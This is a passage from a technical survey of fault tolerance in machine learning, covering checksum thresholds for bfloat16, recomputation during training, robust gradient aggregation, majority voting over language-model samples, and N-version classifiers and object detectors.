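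Locating the error by division fails when the corrupted entry is infinite or NaN, because both differences then become infinite or undefined. Such values are especially harmful in training, where they can spread to all the weights. Liang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ATTNChecker*, studied them in attention, the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others. In four language models, a single infinite value made further training impossible in 55% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the matrix affected. An infinite entry in attention's query matrix spoiled one row of the output, whereas one in the key matrix spoiled several.

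ATTNChecker therefore searches the row or column for the extreme value and rebuilds it from the others. In the example, if the last entry of C were infinite, subtracting the intact 43 from the expected sum of 93 would again give 50. The method divides attention into three sections and checks each one, so an error is less likely to spread beyond a single row or column. It corrected every extreme error that Liang and colleagues injected and slowed training by 7% on average. Returning to a saved state and repeating the step took more than twice as long as a training step. The correction result applies to one error at a time in each section. The method also relies on separate error-correcting codes for the memory and leaves the rest of the network unprotected.

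### Rounding and the errors it hides

The worked example used whole numbers, for which the two sums agree exactly, but real networks round their results. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so it stores 301 as 300, and a row of correct results may no longer add up to its checksum. The check must therefore tolerate differences up to some threshold. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms on healthy hardware, and one that is too high lets real errors pass.

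The classical threshold comes from a bound on rounding errors. This bound holds only if the number of products in each sum, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, this value is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16. The classical formula therefore gives no usable threshold for bfloat16, which many language models use.

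V-ABFT, the method of Gao and colleagues, estimates a threshold for each row from statistics of the two matrices. It needs only the mean μ, the largest value and the smallest value of each row, because these limit the variance:

σ² ≤ (max − μ)(μ − min).

In bfloat16, V-ABFT's thresholds were 48 to 158 times as large as the actual rounding differences, while those of an older method, A-ABFT, were 300 to 4,233 times as large. V-ABFT raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration. On Huawei's Ascend 910B processors, fault-tolerant multiplication with V-ABFT had an average overhead of 11.98%.

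Even this tighter threshold can miss large errors. In one test with 1024 × 1024 matrices whose entries lay between 0 and 1, it was about 2,270. An average entry of the product is about 256, so a single entry could grow to eight times its correct value without being detected. With smaller matrices, V-ABFT detected all flips in the four highest exponent bits, but at most 20% of those in the lowest exponent bit. Larger matrices accumulate more rounding error, which hides larger faults. For one kind of data, detection of flips in the third-lowest exponent bit fell from 73% to zero when the matrices grew to 4096 × 4096. Gao and colleagues point out that a check made before the processor rounds its results to 16 bits could be about a thousand times finer, but this requires changing the multiplication routine.

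*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) bases its threshold on measurements rather than deriving it. Khosla measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 multiplications of 4096 × 4096 matrices. From the largest of these differences, he extrapolated a threshold that should raise one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the results, using 200 samples for each entry in the table.

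| Part of the number | Detected with one flip | Detected with four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Sign bit | 78% | 100% |
| Four highest exponent bits | 83% | 100% |
| Four lowest exponent bits | 69% | 98% |
| Four highest mantissa bits | 5% | 12% |
| Three lowest mantissa bits | 0% | 0% |

The check detected 76% of single flips across all exponent bits, below the 90% target Khosla set before collecting any data. The missed flips in the high bits were probably ones that shrank an entry, so the error was no larger than the entry itself and may have disappeared in the rounding noise of a row with 4,096 entries. The misses in the low mantissa matter less because a network usually tolerates such small changes.

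Khosla also found that detection did not depend on the number of products in each sum, over a range from 512 to 8,192. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that flips in the lower exponent bits became harder to detect with longer sums. The difference may arise because Khosla measured a new threshold for each length, while V-ABFT calculates its threshold from a formula. Khosla's results come from a single type of graphics processor and from faults injected only into finished products. An early version of his analysis failed to count some infinite or undefined differences as alarms, so it missed the most obvious errors.

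Tests on hardware with real faults are less encouraging than either study. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, ran checksums on 15 machines from a production system that were known to produce silent data corruption. They used 32-bit arithmetic because the check had raised false alarms on healthy machines in bfloat16. It flagged errors frequently on only one machine. The corruption may have occurred outside the protected multiplications or been too small to exceed the threshold. The checks may also have reduced the corruption, because they kept the processors less busy and these machines made fewer errors under a lighter load. Ma and colleagues suggest that the faults manufacturers miss when testing chips before delivery may arise more often outside matrix multiplication. High detection rates for injected flips are therefore a poor guide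 to how much real corruption a checksum will find.

### Cheaper checks for language models

A system can also check whether each result is possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an entry of a matrix product cannot be larger in magnitude than the length of its row in A times the length of its column in B. In the worked example, the longest row of A is (3, 4), with length 5, and the longest column of B is (6, 8), with length 10, so no entry of C can exceed 50. The check would detect the corrupted value of 114. It would not detect a flip that turned the 22 in the first row into 30, because 30 is below 50, but the checksum would show a difference of 8.

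In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared Cauchy-Schwarz bounds with V-ABFT checksums in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They flipped between 1 and 256 bits in a layer's output and recorded whether the generated text changed. The bounds retained 99% of V-ABFT's detection capability and reduced the checking overhead by 87%. Neither method raised a false alarm. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that V-ABFT's thresholds may be about as loose as the bounds in these layers, which would partly explain why the bounds did so well.

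In Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, the bounds retained only 55% of V-ABFT's detection capability when protecting the router, the small layer that chooses the experts for each word. The router picks the experts with the highest scores, so a small error can change its choice while every score stays within the bound. Both methods also missed errors that later spread. A language model keeps intermediate results for earlier words in a cache, and a small error that enters the cache affects every word that follows. Fewer undetected errors changed the text when the cache was off.

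Protecting fewer layers also reduces the extra computation. Huang and colleagues proposed checksums only for layers whose output is no longer than their input, because errors do the most harm in layers that compress their input. These layers account for 31% to 32% of the matrix arithmetic in the three models. Protecting them prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss caused by injected faults, depending on the model and the task. They call this share "fault coverage", but it measures the accuracy loss prevented, not the probability of handling a fault. The reduction in computation is estimated from the number of operations, so the actual time saved could differ.

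Another protection tested was replacing float16 with 8-bit integers in the most sensitive layers, because an integer has no exponent bits for a fault to corrupt. This raised Phi's BoolQ score from 79.4% to 81.7% when every answer had a fault, but lowered it from 84.0% to 82.9% when there were no faults, since integers are less precise. By these figures, the change improves average accuracy only if faults hit more than about 32% of answers, far more than any usable computer would produce. Checksums, by contrast, leave correct results unchanged.

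### Faulty workers in parallel training

When a large model is trained, many processors, called workers, each hold a copy of it. Each worker uses its share of the data to compute a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to reduce the model's error. The system normally averages the gradients and uses the result to update every copy. A single worker can ruin the average. If five workers return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1,000 for the same weight, the mean is about 201.

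Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule whose result a minority of wrong gradients cannot move far. The median, taken separately for each weight, gives 1.1. Krum instead selects one whole gradient that lies close to many others. With n workers of which up to f may be faulty, it adds up each gradient's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and chooses the gradient with the smallest total. For the five workers and f = 1, it counts two neighbours per gradient and selects 1.0, which has the smallest total (0.01 + 0.01). Krum requires at least 2f + 3 workers.

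These rules work like voters among identical components, although the workers do not compute exactly the same thing. They treat a gradient that differs from the majority as suspect, which is reasonable if all workers draw their examples from the same pool. In federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data, an honest worker's gradient may differ because its data differ. Suppose six honest workers report 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6 because only the last two have night-time images. The mean is 2, but the median and Krum both give 0, so the model learns nothing from the night-time images. Large differences among honest workers also make an attacker's gradients harder to detect.

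Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, observed that most defences of the time assumed identical data, and they designed attacks that got past them when the data differed. To fix this, they put the gradients into random groups, average each group, and apply the robust rule to the averages. With the six workers in pairs, the two sixes land in different pairs four times out of five. The averages are then 3, 3 and 0, with a median of 3. Over all possible pairings, the median is 2.4 on average, much closer to the mean of 2. However, grouping reduces the number of faults the system can tolerate, because one faulty worker spoils the average of its whole group. With ten workers in pairs, two faulty workers may produce two faulty averages out of five.

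Robust rules also let small errors through, because a slightly wrong gradient looks like an ordinary one. Some training systems therefore check for harmful updates and repeat the last step when they find one. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) applies this method to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### Learned mistakes on sound hardware

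None of these methods can make a model better than it is on faultless hardware. Phi answered 84% of the BoolQ questions correctly without faults, so perfect protection against flipped bits would only restore that score. Its wrong answers to the other 16% outnumber the answers that a random flip would spoil. Identical copies of Phi would repeat these mistakes, and a checksum would find no error in the arithmetic behind them. During training, robust aggregation can't correct for a gap that all the workers' data share, because the workers will send similar gradients.

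## What does repeating a computation catch?

Temporal redundancy means running a computation again on the same hardware, and it can replace a second copy of the hardware if the fault has gone by the second run. It has two uses in machine learning. In training and in most perception models, the same inputs and weights should always give the same result, so any difference between two runs reveals a fault. A language model that samples its words at random gives varying answers even on sound hardware, so a difference between two answers isn't evidence of a hardware fault, but a vote among many answers can remove some of the model's own mistakes.

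Exact comparison requires both runs to add their numbers in the same order. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256 because of rounding, while adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. Once the order is fixed, the comparison needs no threshold, so it finds even the small errors that checksums can't distinguish from rounding differences. It also covers the steps between matrix multiplications. Altenbernd and Wiesner point out that a suitable checksum is difficult or impossible to define for many of these steps.

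### Running a whole training step twice

In the forward pass of a training step, the model computes its output layer by layer. The backward pass then works back from the error in that output to compute the gradient, using the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations. Running every operation in both passes twice would double the arithmetic.

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs everything twice, but much of the second run adds almost no computation. The system takes advantage of activation checkpointing, a common way to save memory in which the software discards most activations and computes them again when the backward pass needs them. (This is different from saving copies of a model from which training can restart, which are also called checkpoints.) Most of the forward pass therefore already runs twice, and SpareTrain only has to compare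 the results.

The backward pass has no such built-in repeat, so SpareTrain postpones repeating that pass's computations until the graphics processor (GPU) would otherwise be idle. Large models are spread over many GPUs, which often wait for data from one another. According to Park and colleagues, communication and waiting took up about 68% of each step for Mistral-Large and 77% for Llama 4 Scout.

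Postponing a check takes memory, because the GPU must keep the operation's inputs and first result until the second run. Suppose there is room for three postponed operations and five are in the queue. The planner removes the two shortest and repeats them immediately, since they take the least time. It then fills the next gap in the schedule with whichever of the remaining three fit best. SpareTrain can also postpone a whole group of operations and store only the values at the group's edges, which reduces the number of stored arrays from 14 to 8 in an example with four layers. It makes most of this plan before training starts, but for mixture-of-experts models it has to plan part of the work during training, because the load on each expert changes with the text.

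On up to 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, full duplication added 3% to 14% overhead compared with unprotected training, and throughput was 12% to 35% higher than with simple duplication. These figures imply that simple duplication lengthened a step by less than 60%, rather than doubling it, because it repeats the arithmetic but not the communication. The low overhead depends on how much time the GPUs spend waiting. A cluster with faster connections would leave less idle time for the duplicate computation, and in a run without activation checkpointing, the second forward pass would be extra work.

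### Repeating only what other checks miss

It takes less compute to repeat only the computations whose errors would otherwise go unnoticed. To find them, *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into different parts of two small language models during training. It recorded the effect on the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, at its peak and at the end of the run.

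The two rankings differed. Faults in most parts of the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that faded over the following steps. Faults on the query/key path of attention barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. This pattern also appeared when Xia and colleagues injected faults less often, chose another layer, or corrupted a fixed share of each part's values.

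A fault in attention can corrupt the output without making it abnormally large. For each word, the model compares a query with the keys of the other words, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the words' values. If two words have the values 2 and 4 and the correct weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 2.2. A corrupted query might swap the weights and give 3.8. This still lies between 2 and 4, so a monitor that looks for abnormally large numbers would miss the error, and the model would learn from the wrong words. If the fault had instead changed the value 2 to two million, the output would have been large enough to notice.

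TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice in every layer. To avoid storing and comparing them in full, it reduces each set of numbers to two 64-bit fingerprints. The basic operation is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. For example, the XOR of 0101 and 0011 is 0110. If a fault flips the first bit of 0101, the result becomes 1110, which reveals the fault. If it flips the first bit of both numbers, the result is still 0110, so the fault is missed. To make such cancellation unlikely, the second fingerprint mixes each number with its position in the list before combining them.

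TrainSDC has two further protections, which repeat a computation only if they raise an alarm. One compares how much the signal grows within a layer on each GPU with the median of the other GPUs. The other protects the gradients, which are mostly tiny numbers with a 0 in the highest exponent bit. Flipping that bit turns a gradient of 0.0001 into about 3 × 10³⁴. TrainSDC therefore multiplies all gradients by 32,768 during the backward pass and divides them by the same number before the update. The gradient of 0.0001 becomes about 3.3, which has a 1 in the highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit gives practically zero.

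All three protections together slowed training by 1.65% for a model with the architecture of Llama 3.2-1B and by 6.76% for one based on Qwen3-0.6B. When each injection corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended within 0.001 of the fault-free loss. Recomputing the queries and keys contributed little by itself. With 10 corrupted numbers per injection, faults raised the Llama model's final loss by 0.0172, and recomputation alone reduced that increase only to 0.0169. Scaling the gradients alone reduced the increase to 0.0003, which suggests that most of the damage came from corrupted gradients. Neither method was enough against the larger faults without the other protections.

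### Repeating only after an alarm

The approach that needs the least computation is to run each step once and redo it only if the result looks suspicious. Altenbernd and Wiesner look for suspicious updates in the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into changes to the weights. After each step, they calculate the typical size of the changes in every group of weights and take the largest. They raise an alarm if this figure differs from the previous step's by more than a set limit. The limit depends on the average difference early in training and on how much the gradient has just grown. If the gradient's length has grown by 1, the limit is 20 times the average difference, and if it has grown by 4, the limit is 10 times.

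An infinite gradient also raises an alarm. Training software usually shrinks gradients that exceed a maximum length by multiplying them by that maximum divided by their actual length. If the length is infinite, this factor is zero and the whole step's work is lost. In a cluster, one faulty GPU could cause thousands of GPUs to lose their work for that step.

Altenbernd and Wiesner injected a fault about once every 100 steps into models of three sizes. After 10,000 steps, the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, had a loss of 3.61, compared with 3.50 without faults. On average, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. When they detected faults and repeated the affected computations, the final loss matched the fault-free value at all three sizes. The check itself added about 1% to the running time.

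These tests used a single GPU and the kinds of fault that had done the most visible damage. Xia and colleagues tested their own implementation of the detector on six GPUs and measured an overhead of 11% to 12%. When only 10 numbers were corrupt, the detector prevented less than half of the increase in final loss. A detector that reacts to unusually large updates will miss a fault that pushes many updates slightly in the wrong direction.

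The two studies also disagree about the forward pass, where Altenbernd and Wiesner found hardly any lasting harm. They may have missed it because their fault-free runs varied by 0.006 in loss, while those of Xia and colleagues ended within 0.0005 of one another. Xia and colleagues also corrupted far more numbers at a time, which may help explain the disagreement.

### Faults that come back

Comparing the results of two runs doesn't reveal a permanent fault if both runs use the same broken circuit and produce the same wrong answer. Suppose an adder always outputs 0 in the bit worth 8. When it adds 5 and 6, whose sum is 11 (binary 1011), it returns 3 (0011) both times, so the results match.

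Changing the form of the calculation can expose such a fault. If the second run doubles both numbers, the sum is 22 (10110), which already has a 0 in the faulty position. Halving it gives 11, and the mismatch with 3 reveals the fault. Repeating the calculation on another chip would also work, but this is structural redundancy and requires a second chip. A repeat on the same GPU may run on a sound processing unit, because a GPU contains many similar units and does not always assign the same work to the same one.

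Altenbernd and Wiesner rely on this variation to check whether an alarm was justified. They repeat the step and, if the size of the update comes out the same, treat the alarm as false. A permanent fault that corrupts both runs identically would therefore be mistaken for normal training behaviour.

Intermittent faults are another difficulty because they may depend on heat or on how hard the chip is working, and neither changes much between a step and its immediate repeat. Both studies switched off fault injection during the repeat. Altenbernd and Wiesner did so even though their simulated faults lasted up to five steps, and they acknowledge that a real fault could recur. Their recovery figures therefore apply only to faults that have disappeared by the second attempt. If a fault persists, the system has to take the chip out of service.

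### Asking the same model again

The second use of repetition is to catch the model's own mistakes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable word, so asking again should give the same answer. At temperature 1 it draws words according to their probabilities, so each attempt may follow a different line of reasoning.

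In self-consistency, the system collects several such attempts and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning that led to it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points in the original experiments by Wang and colleagues, without further training. Arbuzov and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing between two kinds of error. Voting can remove slips in reasoning because they tend to vary between attempts, but if a gap in the model's knowledge produces the same wrong answer repeatedly, voting selects that answer. This explanation fits the finding that votes converge on the model's most common answer. It is less useful for deciding when to vote, because Arbuzov and colleagues have no way to tell in advance which kind of error a question will produce.

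### Giving each attempt a different prompt

If repeated attempts share too many mistakes, an obvious remedy is to give each attempt different instructions. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3), a competition with 50 problems as hard as those set for the best school students. His system ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b eight times on each problem and took a vote weighted by each attempt's confidence. Besides the standard prompt, he wrote three others, one each telling the model to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, and to identify the type of problem first.

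| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt for all eight | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five standard, one of each other prompt | 40 |
| Three standard, five others | 40 |
| Two of each prompt | 38 |
| Small cases first, all eight | 37 |
| Work backwards, all eight | 39 |
| Identify the type, all eight | 36 |

None of the mixtures clearly helped. The table doesn't support Nitarach's stronger conclusion that more diversity makes the results worse. Each mixture ran once, and the 21 standard runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, so scores of 38 and 40 are well within the usual variation. Another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41, then 38, then 34.

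He gives two plausible reasons for the lack of improvement. At temperature 1, the attempts already take different routes, so varying the prompts adds less variety. The alternative prompts also seem to be weaker. They solved 37.3 problems on average when used alone, two fewer than the standard prompt, so a mixture has to reduce shared mistakes enough to make up for less accurate votes. He also tried the even mixture at temperature 0.5, where attempts are more alike and different prompts should have helped most. It scored 36, against 38 for the standard prompt, though each score again comes from a single run.

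His third argument is that the correlation between attempts was already negative. He calculated it separately for each problem from the number of right answers, v, among N attempts, using p̂ = v/N:

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)].

Substituting v/N for p̂ reduces this to −1/(N − 1), whatever v is. Eight attempts always give −0.143 and three always give −0.5, which are the values he reports. These values therefore contain no information about the model. The correlation that limits voting arises because some problems are harder than others, so a calculation within one problem cannot detect it.

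A better model made more difference than any of the prompts. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average with eight attempts. Giving it 32 attempts lowered the score to 26 in a single run, because the competition's fixed five-hour limit left each attempt less time to finish. The share of correct attempts fell from 61% to 52%.

The method of choosing among the answers could still be improved. According to an analysis by the organisers that Nitarach cites, 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b included at least one right answer for about 45.5 of the 50 problems, about six more than the average score from voting. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of attempts, and part from problems where a wrong answer outvoted the right one. A program that tested each answer against the conditions of the problem could pick out the right answer in some of these cases.

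### A million steps without an error

Even a small error rate can make a long task likely to fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error and almost no chance of completing 1,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with MAKER, a system that uses voting at every step. MAKER repeatedly samples the next step from the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

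The chance that the right answer wins is easy to derive for two candidates. Let p be the probability that a vote is right. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, for example with five votes to two when k = 3. Exchanging right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by the same margin. The first sequence has probability p⁵(1 − p)² and the second p²(1 − p)⁵, so the first is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely. The ratio is the same for every such pair, since the winner is always exactly k votes ahead. The right answer therefore wins with probability

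P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.99, raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a correct result by 99. The table applies this to a task of 1,048,575 steps, assuming independent errors.

| Required lead k | Wrong steps | Chance of completing the task | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
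| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Going from k = 3 to k = 4 takes a third more votes and nearly triples the chance of success. For a task a thousand times as long, k = 6 would be enough. The method is also more efficient than a fixed vote because it adds votes only when the first ones disagree. A majority of three is wrong on about 1 step in 3,400, whereas a required lead of three is wrong almost 300 times less often and uses hardly any more votes.

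This works only if the system votes at each step. If each vote covered 100 steps, only 37% of the votes would be correct on every step, and the system would need many more votes before enough matched. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote.

The test for MAKER was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Using OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini and k = 3, MAKER completed all of them without an error. The model's error rate per step was on the order of 1 in 1,000. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success for k = 3 and 35% for k = 2.

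The task suited the method. Every prompt contained the full strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so the model only had to apply a rule. Each step had one right answer in a fixed format, which made votes trivial to count. The steps were of the same kind and about equally difficult. Because the solution was known, Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose k in advance. Rejected moves had no consequences outside the program. The experiment tested whether a language model could reliably carry out a known plan rather than devise one, and a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Tasks such as writing software rarely divide into steps like these, and two good answers to the same step may look quite different.

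The errors were not entirely independent even here. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 random steps twice and no step was wrong both times, but a sample of this size can easily miss a few unusually hard steps in a million. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and one step took 18 rounds to decide. The researchers reduced such coincidences by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), which they took as signs of confusion. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

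A single hard step can add more risk of failure than all the others together. If the model were right only 60% of the time on one step, voting until one answer led by three votes would give the wrong answer there 23% of the time, and the whole task would fail at least that often. If the model were right less than half the time, requiring a larger lead would make failure more likely.

### Voting across video frames

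A perception system can repeat its task on successive camera frames instead of running the model twice on the same image. For example, a car's pedestrian detector might report a person only if it finds one in at least two of the last three frames. If glare or a brief hardware fault spoils one frame, the result doesn't change as long as the other two agree.

Taking a majority vote over the last three frames delays the system's reaction. When a pedestrian steps into view, the two earlier empty frames outvote the first frame that shows the pedestrian, so the system reacts one frame late. At 30 frames per second, that is 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre. Requiring five of the last nine frames makes the delay four frames, or nearly two metres. Adding frames also helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because consecutive frames are nearly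 identical and tend to produce the same mistakes.

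## How are several different models combined to tolerate one another's mistakes?

An N-version machine learning system applies N-version programming to trained models. It gives the same task to several versions that should make different mistakes and compares their answers before it acts.

The main objection to this method for hand-written software was the cost of having several teams write the same program. In *N-Version Programming for ML Components*, Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020) argue that the objection is weaker for trained models, because a second version takes more computation but no extra programming. They also see more room for improvement, since image networks were often right only 75% to 90% of the time. However, their estimates of the gain come from a mathematical model with an assumed degree of diversity. In that model, adding versions always helped if two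 matching answers were enough for a decision. If the system required a majority, adding versions helped only up to a certain number of hardware faults. But with 32 versions, two could easily agree on a wrong answer, so requiring only two matching answers is a weak check.

### Making the versions differ

Designers can vary the training data, architecture or sensors for each version of a model. They can also start training each version from different random weights, which leads to somewhat different mistakes even with the same architecture and data. They can also place cameras in different positions, or transform the image differently for each version, for example by rotating it slightly or adding noise.

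*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) pairs two networks that use different numbers of bits for their weights and activations. These networks probably share more mistakes than two networks trained on different data.

Some mistakes remain after all these changes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that identified gaps and ambiguities in the specification as important sources of shared faults in hand-written programs. Errors in labels can similarly cause shared faults in trained models. If annotators labelled wheelchair users as vehicles, every version trained on those labels will learn the same mistake.

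Fumio Machida's group at the University of Tsukuba in Japan distinguishes three designs, depending on whether the models, the inputs or both differ.

| Design | Advantage | What the versions still share |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, one input | Needs only one sensor | A dirty lens or an unreadable image |
| One model, different inputs | Needs only one trained model | Every gap in the model's training |
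| Different models, different inputs | Protects against both kinds of mistake | Scenes that are hard for all versions, and faulty labels |

The second design is data diversity, which Ammann and Knight proposed for ordinary programs. A program may fail on one input but work on a slightly different one, so running it on both gives it another chance to produce the right answer. The change to the input must not alter what the right answer is. For example, a handwritten 6 can be shifted by one pixel but not turned upside down, because that would make it a 9.

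The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System*, a web page by Machida's group, illustrates diversity of both models and inputs with 980 images of the handwritten digit 0. A convolutional network misread three of the images, but only two were misread by both that network and two models based on other algorithms. When the group used the convolutional network alone but also gave it noisy and rotated copies of each image, it misread every version of only one image. These counts are too small to show which method is better. They also show only how often at least one answer was right, and voting may not select that answer.

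### When the versions disagree

The simplest rule for combining two versions is to give an answer only if they agree. Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc (2023), in *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems*, tested this rule with a small network that classified each handwritten digit twice, using the original image and a copy shifted up by one pixel. A single classification was right 96.8% of the time. When the system required two matching classifications, 99.5% to 99.9% of the answers it gave were right.

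The study doesn't report how many answers the system withheld, but its figures imply at least 2.8%. The system can give a right answer only if the network reads the original image correctly, which happens 96.8% of the time. If 99.6% of its answers are right, it can answer at most 96.8/99.6, or about 97.2%, of the images it compares. The second reading therefore led the system to withhold most of the wrong answers, but it couldn't add any right ones.

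The second reading also took time and energy. Wakigami and colleagues used small single-board computers and sent about ten images of each kind per second. When images arrived at random times, the average response time was 0.06 seconds for one reading, 0.12 seconds for two readings on a shared computer and 1.77 seconds for two readings on separate computers. The separate computers had to wait for each other, so images queued up. The shared computer avoided long queues by dropping images. After reading an original, it discarded any further originals until the shifted copy arrived, and it compared only 66% of the pairs. When images arrived at regular intervals, the shared computer compared nearly all the pairs and took 0.09 seconds on average. The separate computers used 12.0 watts and the shared one used 9.0.

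With three versions, the system can take a majority vote. *Characterizing Reliability of Three-version Traffic Sign Classifier System through Diversity Metrics* (Wen and Machida, 2023) tested three different networks on five traffic sign datasets. The inputs were the original images, copies with added noise and copies rotated by five degrees. The paper found that three-version systems could be more reliable than single models, especially when both the models and the inputs differed.

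They also tried to predict the reliability of each design from how often its versions failed together. A vote among three models fails if at least two fail. Let P₁₂ be the probability that models 1 and 2 both fail, and P₁₂₃ the probability that all three do. The sum of the three pair probabilities counts each triple failure three times, so the formula subtracts it twice:

P(vote fails) = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃.

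Wen and Machida estimated P₁₂₃, the probability that all three models fail on the same input, by assuming that once one model has failed, the other two fail independently. Suppose each model fails on 10% of signs and each pair fails together on 5%. Under this assumption, P₁₂₃ = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, and a majority vote would fail on 10% of signs, as often as a single model. But if every pair fails on the same 5% of signs, P₁₂₃ is 5% and the vote fails on only 5% of signs.

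Most predictions were within 1.7 percentage points of the measured reliability, except for the design with one model and three inputs. This is accurate enough to choose between designs that differ widely, but an error of 1.7 points is large for a system that fails on only 2% or 3% of signs.

### Weighted votes and ordinary ensembles

If all three models give different answers, there is no majority, and the system can either give no answer or use the answer from the model considered most reliable. In weighted voting, each model's vote counts in proportion to its weight. With three models, if each weight is less than half the total, any two models that agree outvote the third, so the weights affect the result only when all three differ. If one model has more than half the total weight, its answer is always chosen.

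Soft voting averages the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. Suppose three models classify a speed limit sign. One gives 20 a probability of 90% and 70 a probability of 10%, while the other two give them 40% and 60%. A majority vote would choose 70, but the average probabilities are 57% for 20 and 43% for 70, so soft voting chooses 20. This helps if the first model's confidence is justified, but neural networks can also be very confident in wrong answers.

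Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combine soft voting with weights based on risk. For each possible misreading, they multiply its probability by the severity of its consequences. Reading a limit of 20 as 70 counts for more than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing, because both crossing signs tell the driver to take care. Models with a lower total risk receive more weight. In their tests with three networks, the method improved accuracy and reduced the number of severe misreadings.

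Ordinary ensembles also use soft voting. Practitioners average the outputs of several models because the average is usually more accurate than a single model, and the ensemble answers every time. In the speed-limit example, the average does not show that two of the three models read 70. An N-version system could treat the disagreement as a warning, withhold its answer and let the car slow down. The same models can be used in either system, and an ensemble that withholds its answer when the highest average is too low works much like an N-version system.

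The two approaches, however, measure success differently. For an ordinary ensemble, a missing answer lowers accuracy. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) defines reliability as the probability that a system doesn't output an error, so withholding an answer doesn't lower reliability. By this definition, a system that never answers is perfectly reliable, so a reliability figure is useful only together with the share of answers withheld.

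### Outputs that are never quite the same

Two traffic sign classifiers agree if they output the same label, but comparing object detectors is harder. Each detector outputs a list of boxes with labels and positions, and two detectors almost never produce exactly the same box. The system therefore has to match the boxes that refer to the same object before it can count votes.

The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If one box is 10 pixels wide and another of the same size is 2 pixels further to the right, the IoU is 8/12, or 0.67. If the second box is 4 pixels further to the right, the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43. With the common threshold of 0.5, the system would treat the boxes in the second case as two objects with one vote each. A rule that requires both detectors to agree would discard both boxes,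 even though both detectors had found the pedestrian.

After matching the boxes, the system applies one of three rules. The affirmative rule keeps every object that at least one detector reported, the consensus rule keeps those reported by at least half the detectors, and the unanimous rule keeps those reported by all of them. With two detectors, the affirmative and consensus rules are the same, because one detector is half of the total.

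Some outputs are difficult to combine because their average can be unsafe. If one model steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their outputs would lead straight into it. deVadoss and Artzt suggest converting such outputs into a small set of commands, such as "brake" or "continue", and voting on those. This makes voting easy but loses the details that distinguished the original outputs.

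### Measuring what detectors have in common

The result of a vote depends on both the detectors and the voting rule, so it doesn't show whether the detectors complement each other. Nagao and Machida therefore propose two measures that require no voting rule. These extend measures by Machida (2019) that counted a whole image as wrong if it contained even one mistake.

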